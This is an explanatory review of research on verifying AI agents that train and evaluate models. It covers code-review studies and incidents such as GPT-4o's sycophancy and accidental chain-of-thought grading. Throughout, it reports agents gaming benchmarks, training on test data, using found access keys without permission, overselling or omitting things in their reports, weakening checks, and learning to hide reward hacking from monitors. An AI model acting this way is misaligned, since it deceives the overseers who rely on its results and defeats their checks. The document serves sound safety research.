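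Companies may soon want a model to help train a more capable successor. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 to train. Opus 4.8 is slightly stronger than Sonnet 5 on a general index of ability. The checkpoint had received some safety-related training, but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. The researchers rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, increased over-refusal, or made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested.

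Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

That is an impressive result for so little data, but the comparison favours Sonnet 5. It spent the 60 hours optimising its score on a Petri audit, and the 65% is its score on that audit, so Petri could not serve as an independent test as it had in the main trial. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the trial covered only ten kinds of misbehaviour, and Anthropic notes that production training has to deal with others, such as political bias. Nobody has tested whether the gains would survive the long reinforcement learning (training with a reward) that a released model also goes through.

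### The earlier weak-to-strong study

Some of the checks in the August trial address problems that had appeared in an earlier one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 an open research problem: how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

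PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If teacher is 60%, ceiling is 80% and student is 70%, the PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at predicting which chat answers people prefer. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents could submit results for scoring as often as they liked, so they had been optimising for the same test that produced the 0.97.

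The agents also found shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted:

- They found patterns in the datasets that gave away likely answers without any help from the weak teacher.
- They trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built on it.
- They used feedback from the scoring system to work out some of the hidden answers.
- On a coding task, they ran the programs to see whether they worked, which bypassed both models.

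The researchers changed the setup to block the shortcuts they found, but the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that used shortcuts, and recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

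Wen and colleagues had prepared out-of-distribution tests partly to expose such tricks. These tests use problems that are harder than the training data or come from different sources. In mathematics and coding, some methods that relied on patterns in the data still passed, presumably because the new problems contained the same patterns. Harder questions from a similar source are therefore not enough, and the researchers recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

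Two of the methods from the chat task were also tested on mathematics and coding, with some retuning of settings allowed. The better one had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor for code.

In the production trial, Wen and colleagues applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training system, and it gained only half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full account identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78. The result shows that a large gain on a 4-billion-weight model is weak evidence of a gain in production, but not that agents' methods generally fail at scale, because the team tried only one idea and suspects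 that its simple way of reading the base model's preferences was at fault.

### Inflated results in other trials

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe InnovationEval, a harder test from the research organisation Epoch AI. Agents get no list of benchmarks to improve on and must invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and no knowledge of the published technique.

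Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of the published technique's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. After Owen and Bye adjusted for this and left out parts that fell outside the task, the figure was 15%. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still did not match the published technique. The evaluation covers a single technique, so it is weak evidence of how agents would do on other research problems.

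Its findings on honesty matter more for a checker. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until luck produced better scores, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both reports described their methods as new, although the agents had based them on existing work and the methods had little effect. Few statements in the reports were false, but omissions made them misleading. The reviewers found the omissions by comparing each report with the agent's full record. Every method in the August trial also had a full record, and repeated runs were the most common form of cheating there too.

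In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank and colleagues gave agents ten hours on one GPU to train a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to do well on a given benchmark. The models trained by the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own tuned versions, though agents beat those versions on some narrow tasks. Some agents trained models on the test questions, submitted a model that someone else had already tuned, or generated data without permission using access keys they had found.

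The design made some of this easier. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), the agents received the program that scores their model on the test set and could work as they liked under a short list of rules. Chen and colleagues kept the test questions out of the agents' reach. Replaying the training from the declared starting checkpoint would also expose a borrowed model.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has measured cheating on long tasks more generally. METR (2026) found that the agent had exploited the evaluation or otherwise cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. This is not directly comparable with the 2.4% in the August trial, which is a share of all methods, successful or not. The rate among apparent successes is more relevant to someone deciding whether to accept a finished piece of work.

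Cheating on this scale can make a measurement almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR estimated the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The Decoder reports that METR considers neither figure reliable, and that the model had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model.

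### Which checks caught which errors

No single check in these trials caught every kind of error, and several errors passed the check that seemed most relevant.

| Error | Passed | Caught by |
|---|---|---|
| A fix that works on only one benchmark | The benchmark that the agents optimised | Other benchmarks for the same misbehaviour |
| Safety gained by refusing harmless requests | Safety scores | An over-refusal gate, if the increase was large |
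| Worse instruction following | The capability gate, ten times out of ten | Comparing the results of all ten runs |
| Repeated runs reported as progress | The agent's own report | The full record of the agent's work |
| Tricks that exploit patterns in a dataset | Some out-of-distribution tests | Inspecting the method |
| A method that does not transfer to production | Tests on small models | A production trial |

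The table omits the frozen paper because Chen and colleagues report no error that it exposed. Its main value may be in preventing agents from changing their story, and it is hard to count how often that happens. Chen and colleagues also do not say how many methods the two code monitors rejected, so readers cannot tell how much the monitors contributed.

All of these checks test for problems that somebody had anticipated. In the August trial, the capability gate covered knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, so a method could have damaged the model's coding or its command of other languages and still passed. The safety benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples each. By the 3/n bound, even a perfect score on 200 examples is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, so the benchmarks could not rule out rare misbehaviour. None of the checks compared the weights or activations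 of the old and new models, a comparison that might have suggested what else to test.

The checks in the main trial would give good evidence about how the flattery fine-tune affected flattery, and some evidence about how it affected mathematics. They would not show whether the new model had become colder towards people in distress or still refused dangerous requests.

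## Studies of code review for AI-written changes

Before anybody tests a new model, a reviewer can read the code that will train and score it. Software companies already review most changes this way. A programmer or an agent submits the new code as a pull request, and somebody else reads it before it is merged into the main codebase. Most studies of code review cover ordinary software, where a fault often causes a visible failure. Training code is harder to review because a faulty run can look just like a good one.

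### Faults that ordinary tests miss

An ordinary software test runs code on a sample input and compares the output with the expected one. Training code can pass every such test, finish without an error and save a checkpoint, yet still teach the model the wrong behaviour or report a false result. The flattery fine-tune could fail in this way at several points.

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. In a chat fine-tune, it usually measures only how well the model predicts the assistant's words. Suppose the agent leaves out the setting that excludes the users' words, and users wrote 60% of the text. Most of the training then teaches the model to imitate users hoping for praise. The loss still falls steadily, so the training log looks normal.

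Test data can also leak into the training set. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 flattery test prompts appear there in slightly different words. The new model overpraises on 5% of those prompts and on 35% of the other 800, so its measured rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 35% = 29%. The old model's rate was 40%. The agent reports an 11-point improvement, but the improvement is 5 points on prompts the model has not seen. A program that looks for exact copies would miss the reworded prompts.

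The scoring script may have a bug too. Suppose a second model judges each answer, and the script counts an answer as free of flattery whenever it cannot read the verdict. If the new model writes longer answers and the judge runs out of space on 30% of them, a true flattery rate of 40% is measured as 28%, even though the model has not improved. A test that gives the script a complete verdict will not catch this bug.

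Each of these faults may be only a few lines long. To spot them, a reviewer has to know what those lines are supposed to do and sometimes has to compare several files.

### Experiments with reviewers

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants each reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a suggested revision. The researchers varied how complex the code was and whether the suggestion was labeled as coming from a human or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect suggestions more often when the code was complex. The labels had no statistically supported effect, and there was no good evidence that they changed the effect of complexity.

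The experiment may have missed a small effect of the labels, but a company should not count on an "AI-written" tag to make its reviewers more careful. The complexity result is a bad sign for reviews of training code, where the meaning of one line may depend on how several programs split, shuffle and weight the data.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports an older experiment that compared human reviewers with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to criticise Python code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good review should find. Contractors then rated reviews without knowing who or what had written them, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write reviews that would get high ratings.

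The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code where ChatGPT had made the errors itself, raters preferred the model's review to the human one 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think people did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because some did not know the software libraries involved. They add that it must be possible to find people who would have beaten the models.

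CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did, and longer reviews listed more bugs, both real and imaginary. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own. This kind of editing helps remove false alarms, but it may do little to catch bugs that the model missed.

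The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person who checked the answer with the help of its criticism substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a criticism. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Still, flagging suspect answers is useful to a company that cannot check everything twice.

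The code in these tests was short and came without the rest of a project, and AI reviewers have improved a lot since 2024. The human results may be less out of date. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested a harder task in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. Human auditors scored 0.59 at telling flawed research from sound research, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best AI auditors scored about 0.74.

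### OpenAI's code reviewer

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* how they built an AI reviewer that now comments on pull requests throughout OpenAI, and what happened when engineers used it. By October 2025, the reviewer was also handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

Any such reviewer has to balance precision, the share of its comments that are correct, against recall, the share of real faults that it finds. Trębacz and colleagues put precision first and accepted a modest loss of recall. Their reasoning is that engineers will bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, and a reviewer that people bypass protects nobody. They want comments that maximise

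P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is the cost a correct comment avoids, C_verification is the cost of having a person check the comment, and C_false alarm is the further damage a wrong comment does. The table applies the formula to three comments, using invented figures in minutes of staff time.

| Comment | Chance it is correct | Saved if correct | Cost of checking | Extra cost if wrong | Net value |
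|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This function may crash | 60% | 180 | 20 | 15 | +82 |
| This variable name has a typo | 90% | 5 | 5 | 15 | −2 |
| Test data may have leaked into training | 5% | 10,000 | 60 | 15 | +426 |

The comment about the typo is probably right but still not worth making. The comment about the leak has only a 1 in 20 chance of being right, but it has the highest value because a leak could invalidate a whole training run. The formula that justifies putting precision first for ordinary code can therefore justify putting recall first for training code. The danger is that engineers may stop reading the comments after repeated false alarms, which would make each later false alarm more harmful. A company could limit the damage by asking for such comments only on the files that handle the loss, the data and the scoring. OpenAI's reviewer lets a team do this by setting its own balance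 in the instructions stored with its code.

Checking a reviewer's comments can be difficult even for an expert. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes several occasions when a comment on her own code looked wrong but turned out, after an hour of investigating, to be right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to judge the reviewer's comments found this hard to do for code they did not maintain.

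Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to every file in the project's repository and let it run code. It then caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms, and further training for code review improved it again. This access is close to essential for reviewing training code. For example, a change to the script that builds the training set may look harmless unless the reviewer can check whether the same prompts appear in the test set.

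The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote entirely by itself. Authors change their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. These figures don't measure accuracy directly, because an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. The reviewer may also have missed faults in the other 64% of Codex's pull requests.

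Trębacz and colleagues also measured recall, using faults that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. At every level of computation they tried, the newer reviewer found a larger share of these faults in human-written code than in code written by Codex. Its recall also fell faster on the AI-written code when they gave it less computation. They still conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both, based on how often code authors act on its comments.

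That conclusion is hard to accept without more evidence, because the same underlying model both writes and reviews the code. The recall gap might only mean that Codex's faults are subtler. But if the model cannot recognise some of its own mistakes, this test would understate the problem, since it includes only faults that an AI reviewer had found. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that no clean, direct measurement exists and rely on indirect signs. One encouraging sign is that fewer accepted changes have later needed bug fixes, though they give no figures.

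They also warn that engineers may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee. Trębacz says in her talk that people have already started to rely on the reviewer this way.

### Pull requests in open-source projects

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular open-source projects. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 that did, 59% had comments only from agents, 10% only from people, and the rest from both. People left a recorded review on about 16% of all pull requests. They may have reviewed more, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

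Review coverage seems to be improving. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests without any review fell from over 50% in about May 2025 to roughly 12% in February 2026, close to the human rate of 14%. The two studies used different samples, so their overall rates may differ. *3100 Opinions* also found that, among projects that accept some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. The researchers suggest that projects save their attention for riskier changes. That may be sensible for an ordinary program, but in AI research, companies use tests and scoring scripts to decide whether to accept a new model.

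*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared what reviewers wrote in 278,790 conversations about specific blocks of code from 300 projects. Reviewers can attach replacement code to a comment, and the researchers counted such a suggestion as adopted if the final code moved closer to it. The table gives their figures, and the last two rows are calculated from their totals and rates.

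| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Number adopted | about 14,500 | about 14,600 |
| Adopted suggestions about defects | about 330 | about 5,500 |

The AI reviewers contributed as many adopted suggestions as people did, and far more adopted suggestions about defects, despite their low adoption rate. The last row probably exaggerates the difference, because people may often describe a defect without writing the replacement code. The AI reviewers also made about 73,000 suggestions that nobody adopted, which either took somebody's time or went unread. Nobody replied to the AI reviewer in at least 85% of the conversations it started.

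The researchers then looked at 383 rejected AI suggestions that had received a reply. In 29% of cases the suggestion was wrong. In 24% the author fixed the code in a different way, so some rejected suggestions had pointed to a real problem. In another 11%, someone said the problem was fixed, but the researchers found no matching change in the code.

Review conversations were 11.8% longer when an agent had written the code, partly because agents offered to do things they could not do. Yet only 17% of the human reviewers' opening comments on agent-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something, compared with 31% for human-written code. Reviewers of agent-written code therefore less often asked the kind of question that might expose a wrong loss function. The study does not show why. Reviewers may expect less from an agent's explanation, or agents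 may explain their changes more fully in advance.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, by the same team (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), tracked 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects as the projects began using AI reviewers. Review became significantly faster in two of the three groups of projects once agents took part. The largest drop in the time to a decision was 4.5 days per thousand lines of code, from 10.4. Review speed did not change significantly in the third group, whose projects had adopted simpler AI reviewers early and heavily.

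Faster reviews were not necessarily better. The researchers looked for six warning signs, including changes of more than 500 lines, missing descriptions and heavy reliance on one reviewer. After AI reviewers arrived, at least one sign appeared in 69% to 76% of pull requests that only people reviewed, and in 78% to 94% of those in most of the groups with AI reviewers. Most of the increase came from reliance on one reviewer, which the researchers defined as the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that a project runs on every change will trigger this sign automatically, so the increase is not evidence that more bugs got through. It does mean that many more changes now depend on a single model's review.

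The study also shows that the speed came from leaving the inspection to agents. In 75% to 95% of the reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, the agents inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. In one example, the person could not reproduce the bug but thought the change looked reasonable, and the project accepted it.

### How often agents oversell their work

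A reviewer who reads only an agent's summary needs that summary to be honest. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research lab Transluce measured how often agents oversell, which means leading a reasonable user to think the work is materially better, more complete or better tested than the record shows. A misleading account counts as overselling only if the agent could easily have given an accurate one. For example, the agent may report a test it never ran, leave out an error it saw or claim to have finished something it did not do.

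Transluce analysed 8,600 real sessions, some from its own staff and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of open-source developers' work with coding agents. A language model judged each session against detailed rules, and a second model challenged every verdict of severe misconduct. The judge found some overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own. Severe cases made up 1.8%. In one, an agent tried to ask a user sixteen questions but received only blank replies because the tool was broken. It then invented all sixteen answers and recorded them as the user's decisions.

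The 34.7% includes minor cases, such as an agent that listed a menu link as "verified working" on a page it could not open. It also includes false claims that the agent later corrected. But the judge was better at spotting false statements than omissions, and omissions were the main fault in the agents' reports on InnovationEval. Nobody can say why the two rates differ so much, because the users, tasks and models were all different.

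If 1.8% of sessions contain severe overselling and a company accepts work from 100 independent sessions, the chance that at least one of the 100 contains it is 1 − 0.982¹⁰⁰, or 84%. The study also found that in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions, agents severely weakened a check on their own work without permission.

For training code, the rate of overselling may be higher than these averages. Ryan Greenblatt, whose account in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* prompted Transluce's study, found that such problems were concentrated in work that a program could not easily check. He often gives agents long, difficult tasks with little supervision, which he says probably makes the problem more common and more visible than in typical use. An agent that designs and runs a fine-tune works under much the same conditions.

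### Whether people must read the code

Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wants people to spend less time reading code and more time improving specifications and automated checks. Lichtenberg reported in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* (2026) that by June 2026 Cherny had not written a line of code by hand for eight months. Cherny has published a series of steps towards greater automation. On the later steps, when an agent makes a mistake, the team asks what information the model lacked instead of whether anybody read the code. He says this requires Claude to have a way to test its own work from start to finish, and that a team should learn to trust its automated checks before it cuts back further on reading code.

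The strongest argument on his side is the volume of code. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to organising software work, points out that line-by-line review made sense when people wrote the code but cannot keep up when agents write most of it. McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent 50 minutes on one short piece of code, and at that rate 100 pieces would take more than 80 hours. A better specification also improves every later change, whereas catching a bug in review fixes only one change. The experiments give little reason to think that tired people reading complex code would do better than a good AI reviewer.

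But his approach depends on the automated checks being right, and in AI research the check is often the part that is wrong. The leaked test data and the scoring bug in the flattery example would both produce a better score, so a team that investigated mistakes only when a check failed would never find either one.

An August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong argues that people should understand research code, because checking it against a specification takes judgement. Nobody can list every requirement in advance. A specification may not mention, for instance, that one type of example is far rarer than the others, or that a calculation becomes unstable with very small numbers. Repeated testing removes only the errors that affect the test results, and researchers make this worse when they investigate only disappointing results. Documentation doesn't solve the problem if the same agent wrote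 the documentation and the code. The essay concedes that understanding the code is not enough, since some harm would not show up in any review of code or data. It recommends concentrating expert review on the most important code.

The overselling rates support the essay's distrust of agents' own accounts. Some of the comparison between code and specification can be automated. A monitor in the August trial compared each agent's paper with its code, but it is a language model and may miss things. The essay's weak point is its confidence in expert reviewers. It calls expert code review the most reliable method known, but people in the experiments missed many faults even when they had plenty of time. None of the studies tested what the essay recommends, a team that thoroughly understands its own training code. The contractors and most of the other participants were reading code they had not written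 and did not maintain.

That kind of understanding is also becoming harder to get. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* reports that Claude now helps write every pull request on the Claude Code team, so finding out who made a change is no longer enough to explain it. The team's engineers ask Claude instead. If Claude misunderstood the task when it wrote the code, its explanation may repeat the misunderstanding.

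In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues raise a different objection to relying on repeated testing. They argue that in most fields, later research or real use eventually exposes a mistake that one experiment missed. AI safety work cannot count on this, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anybody finds the error.

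This argument describes what could happen, not a measured rate, and its strength depends on the claim under review. If a scoring bug makes the flattery fine-tune look better than it is, users will keep receiving flattery, somebody will notice, and the company will have lost some time. Something similar happened when Anthropic tried an agent's method on Claude Sonnet 4 and the gain seen in small models disappeared. But the first sign of a bug in the test for dangerous medical advice may be an injured user. Trial and error is therefore a reasonable way to check many effect claims, but a poor way to check preservation claims about rare, serious harm.

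### When the author and the reviewer share blind spots

As with audits of fine-tunes, a second check of the code adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes. If two AI reviewers each miss 30% of faults independently, only 9% of faults get past both, but two copies that miss the same faults still let 30% through. An agent reviewing its own code has the same problem, because whatever led it to write the wrong loss function may also lead it to judge that function correct.

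Self-review is already common when agents check agents' code. Only 928 of Zhong and colleagues' 278,790 conversations involved an AI reviewer commenting on an agent's code, but in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own work. Shared blind spots could explain OpenAI's lower recall on Codex's code, but so could harder bugs. To separate the two explanations, researchers could collect faults that one model made in training code, have people confirm them, and compare how many that model and an equally capable model from another company can find. None of these studies made this comparison.

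For now, a company can reduce the risk by using a reviewer from a different model family and by having people look for faults before they see the AI's comments. The second measure takes longer than editing a finished review, which is what McAleese and colleagues' contractors did, but it gives people a better chance of finding faults the model missed.

Doing this for every pull request is impractical. The code that defines the loss, separates training data from test data and calculates the scores is usually a small part of the total, and many proposed changes rely on the same few files. Cherny's automated checks are only as good as those files, so the expert attention recommended in the LessWrong essay is best directed at them. For the flattery fine-tune, the company could have an AI review most of the agent's code, but require a person to read every edit to the loss, the data split or the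 scoring script, however small.

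## Case reports of training changes that went wrong

Several AI companies have published accounts of training changes that passed their checks and then had side effects. People made the best-documented changes, and only one case clearly involves faulty code written by an AI. The accounts still help in judging changes that AI agents propose, because a company would put those changes through many of the same checks.

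### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's staff had designed the change. According to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. Instead, the model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

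Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that sycophantic models sometimes win approval by exploiting quirks in the people who rate their answers instead of improving the answers. OpenAI's explanation fits that description. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

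A small change in how much each reward counts can make training favour flattery over candour. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a candid one on the main reward but 0.6 higher on user ratings. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward, flattery changes the total by 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.6 = −0.12, so training favours candour. If they make up 30%, the change is 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.6 = +0.04, so training favours flattery.

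Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests, but the ones that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The earlier experiments with repeated weight edits suggest that changes should be tested in combination. OpenAI did test the combined model, but this didn't help because none of the tests measured the behaviour that had changed.

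The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had just added to training. Good ratings were therefore much better evidence that the model had learned to get good ratings than that it had improved. An A/B test like this could also wrongly reject the flattery fine-tune, since some users may give a more candid model lower ratings.

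The only warning came from some expert testers, who said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

User feedback and internal signals made the problem clear within two days of the full release. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

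### A reward that spread beyond its prompt

One remedy in OpenAI's first account was to let users choose from several default personalities. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another side effect, which came from training one of these personalities, called "Nerdy". People had designed a reward to make the model playful and nerdy when a system prompt specified that style. The reward also happened to give higher scores to metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

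After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of "goblin" asked for the word to be included in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. No test score had fallen and no training measure had spiked. The habit didn't look alarming, and nobody traced the cause at that point.

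The habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Per answer, that is about 78 times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

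That explained the goblins in Nerdy answers, but a third of the goblins appeared elsewhere. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that their use increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only with it. The company also describes how the habit can reinforce itself. The model writes more answers with goblins, some of those answers become fine-tuning data, and the next round of training strengthens the habit. OpenAI found many examples with goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

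OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress these mentions.

Mentioning goblins is mostly harmless, but the same thing could happen with a more serious habit. If an agent proposes a reward that applies only to one type of prompt, a checker should test the model on other types too. Comparing how often each word appears in the old and new models' answers would also have been an easy way to notice this problem earlier.

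### Penalties that reached the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and companies read it to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI argued for this in 2025 partly because a second language model can read the reasoning even when the code is too long for people to review. This monitoring works only if the model keeps writing down what it is doing. If training rewards or punishes the reasoning itself, the model may learn to leave out the parts that reveal misbehaviour.

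*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened by accident, because a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. Passages from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), give more detail. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

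If the 26% fairly measures how much hacking increased, the figures for every 100 hacks at the start are as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

The number of hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it did mention fell by only about 10%. Much of the 61% drop in hacking-related words must therefore have another cause, such as briefer or vaguer mentions. A checker who counted those words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had increased.

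In a similar run at Google with the reasoning hidden from the scoring process, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although it comes from a single pair of small runs. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

OpenAI made a similar mistake with models that it released. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that some of the company's reward programs had access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 Thinking, several smaller models and every Instant model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI had a policy against this and treats the incidents as failures of its processes. It found them with a new automated system that scans training runs for this error. Its tests showed no clear decline in how well the models'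 reasoning reveals misbehaviour, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

The safety organisation Redwood Research examined that evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with it. OpenAI had compared scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that could not, and found no obvious difference. But even two graders that cannot see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time if their instructions differ slightly, so the comparison could miss it if seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores.

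Even a 1% effect can involve many tokens in a large training run. OpenAI used the affected grader for 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. If that training covered 10 trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, the reasoning could have changed the score on 1.5 billion tokens (1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion) without OpenAI noticing.

Redwood's main worry is that the model might once have mentioned harmful goals in a tiny share of its reasoning, such as 0.1% of the affected attempts, and then learned not to. That would be 15 in every million attempts overall. The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The general measure of how revealing the reasoning is would probably not detect such a change. Redwood thinks it plausible but unlikely (about 3%) that the training suppressed something of this kind. Overall, it says OpenAI's evidence removed about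 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing these models.

Anthropic had already made the same error more than once. Redwood's review, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, reports that 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exposed the models' reasoning. It adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on monitoring that reasoning, so protecting this monitoring was not a top priority.

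These errors damage, or could damage, one of the tools that companies use to check models and the agents that train them. Comparing final answers would not reveal the damage. Before the run starts, a person or a program can look for the errors by checking in the training code which parts of a model's output each reward program receives.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write faster CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on NVIDIA's chips. This is the case in which an AI clearly wrote the faulty code. The system generated many versions of each kernel and kept improving the best ones. The company reported that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, software that many researchers use to train models.

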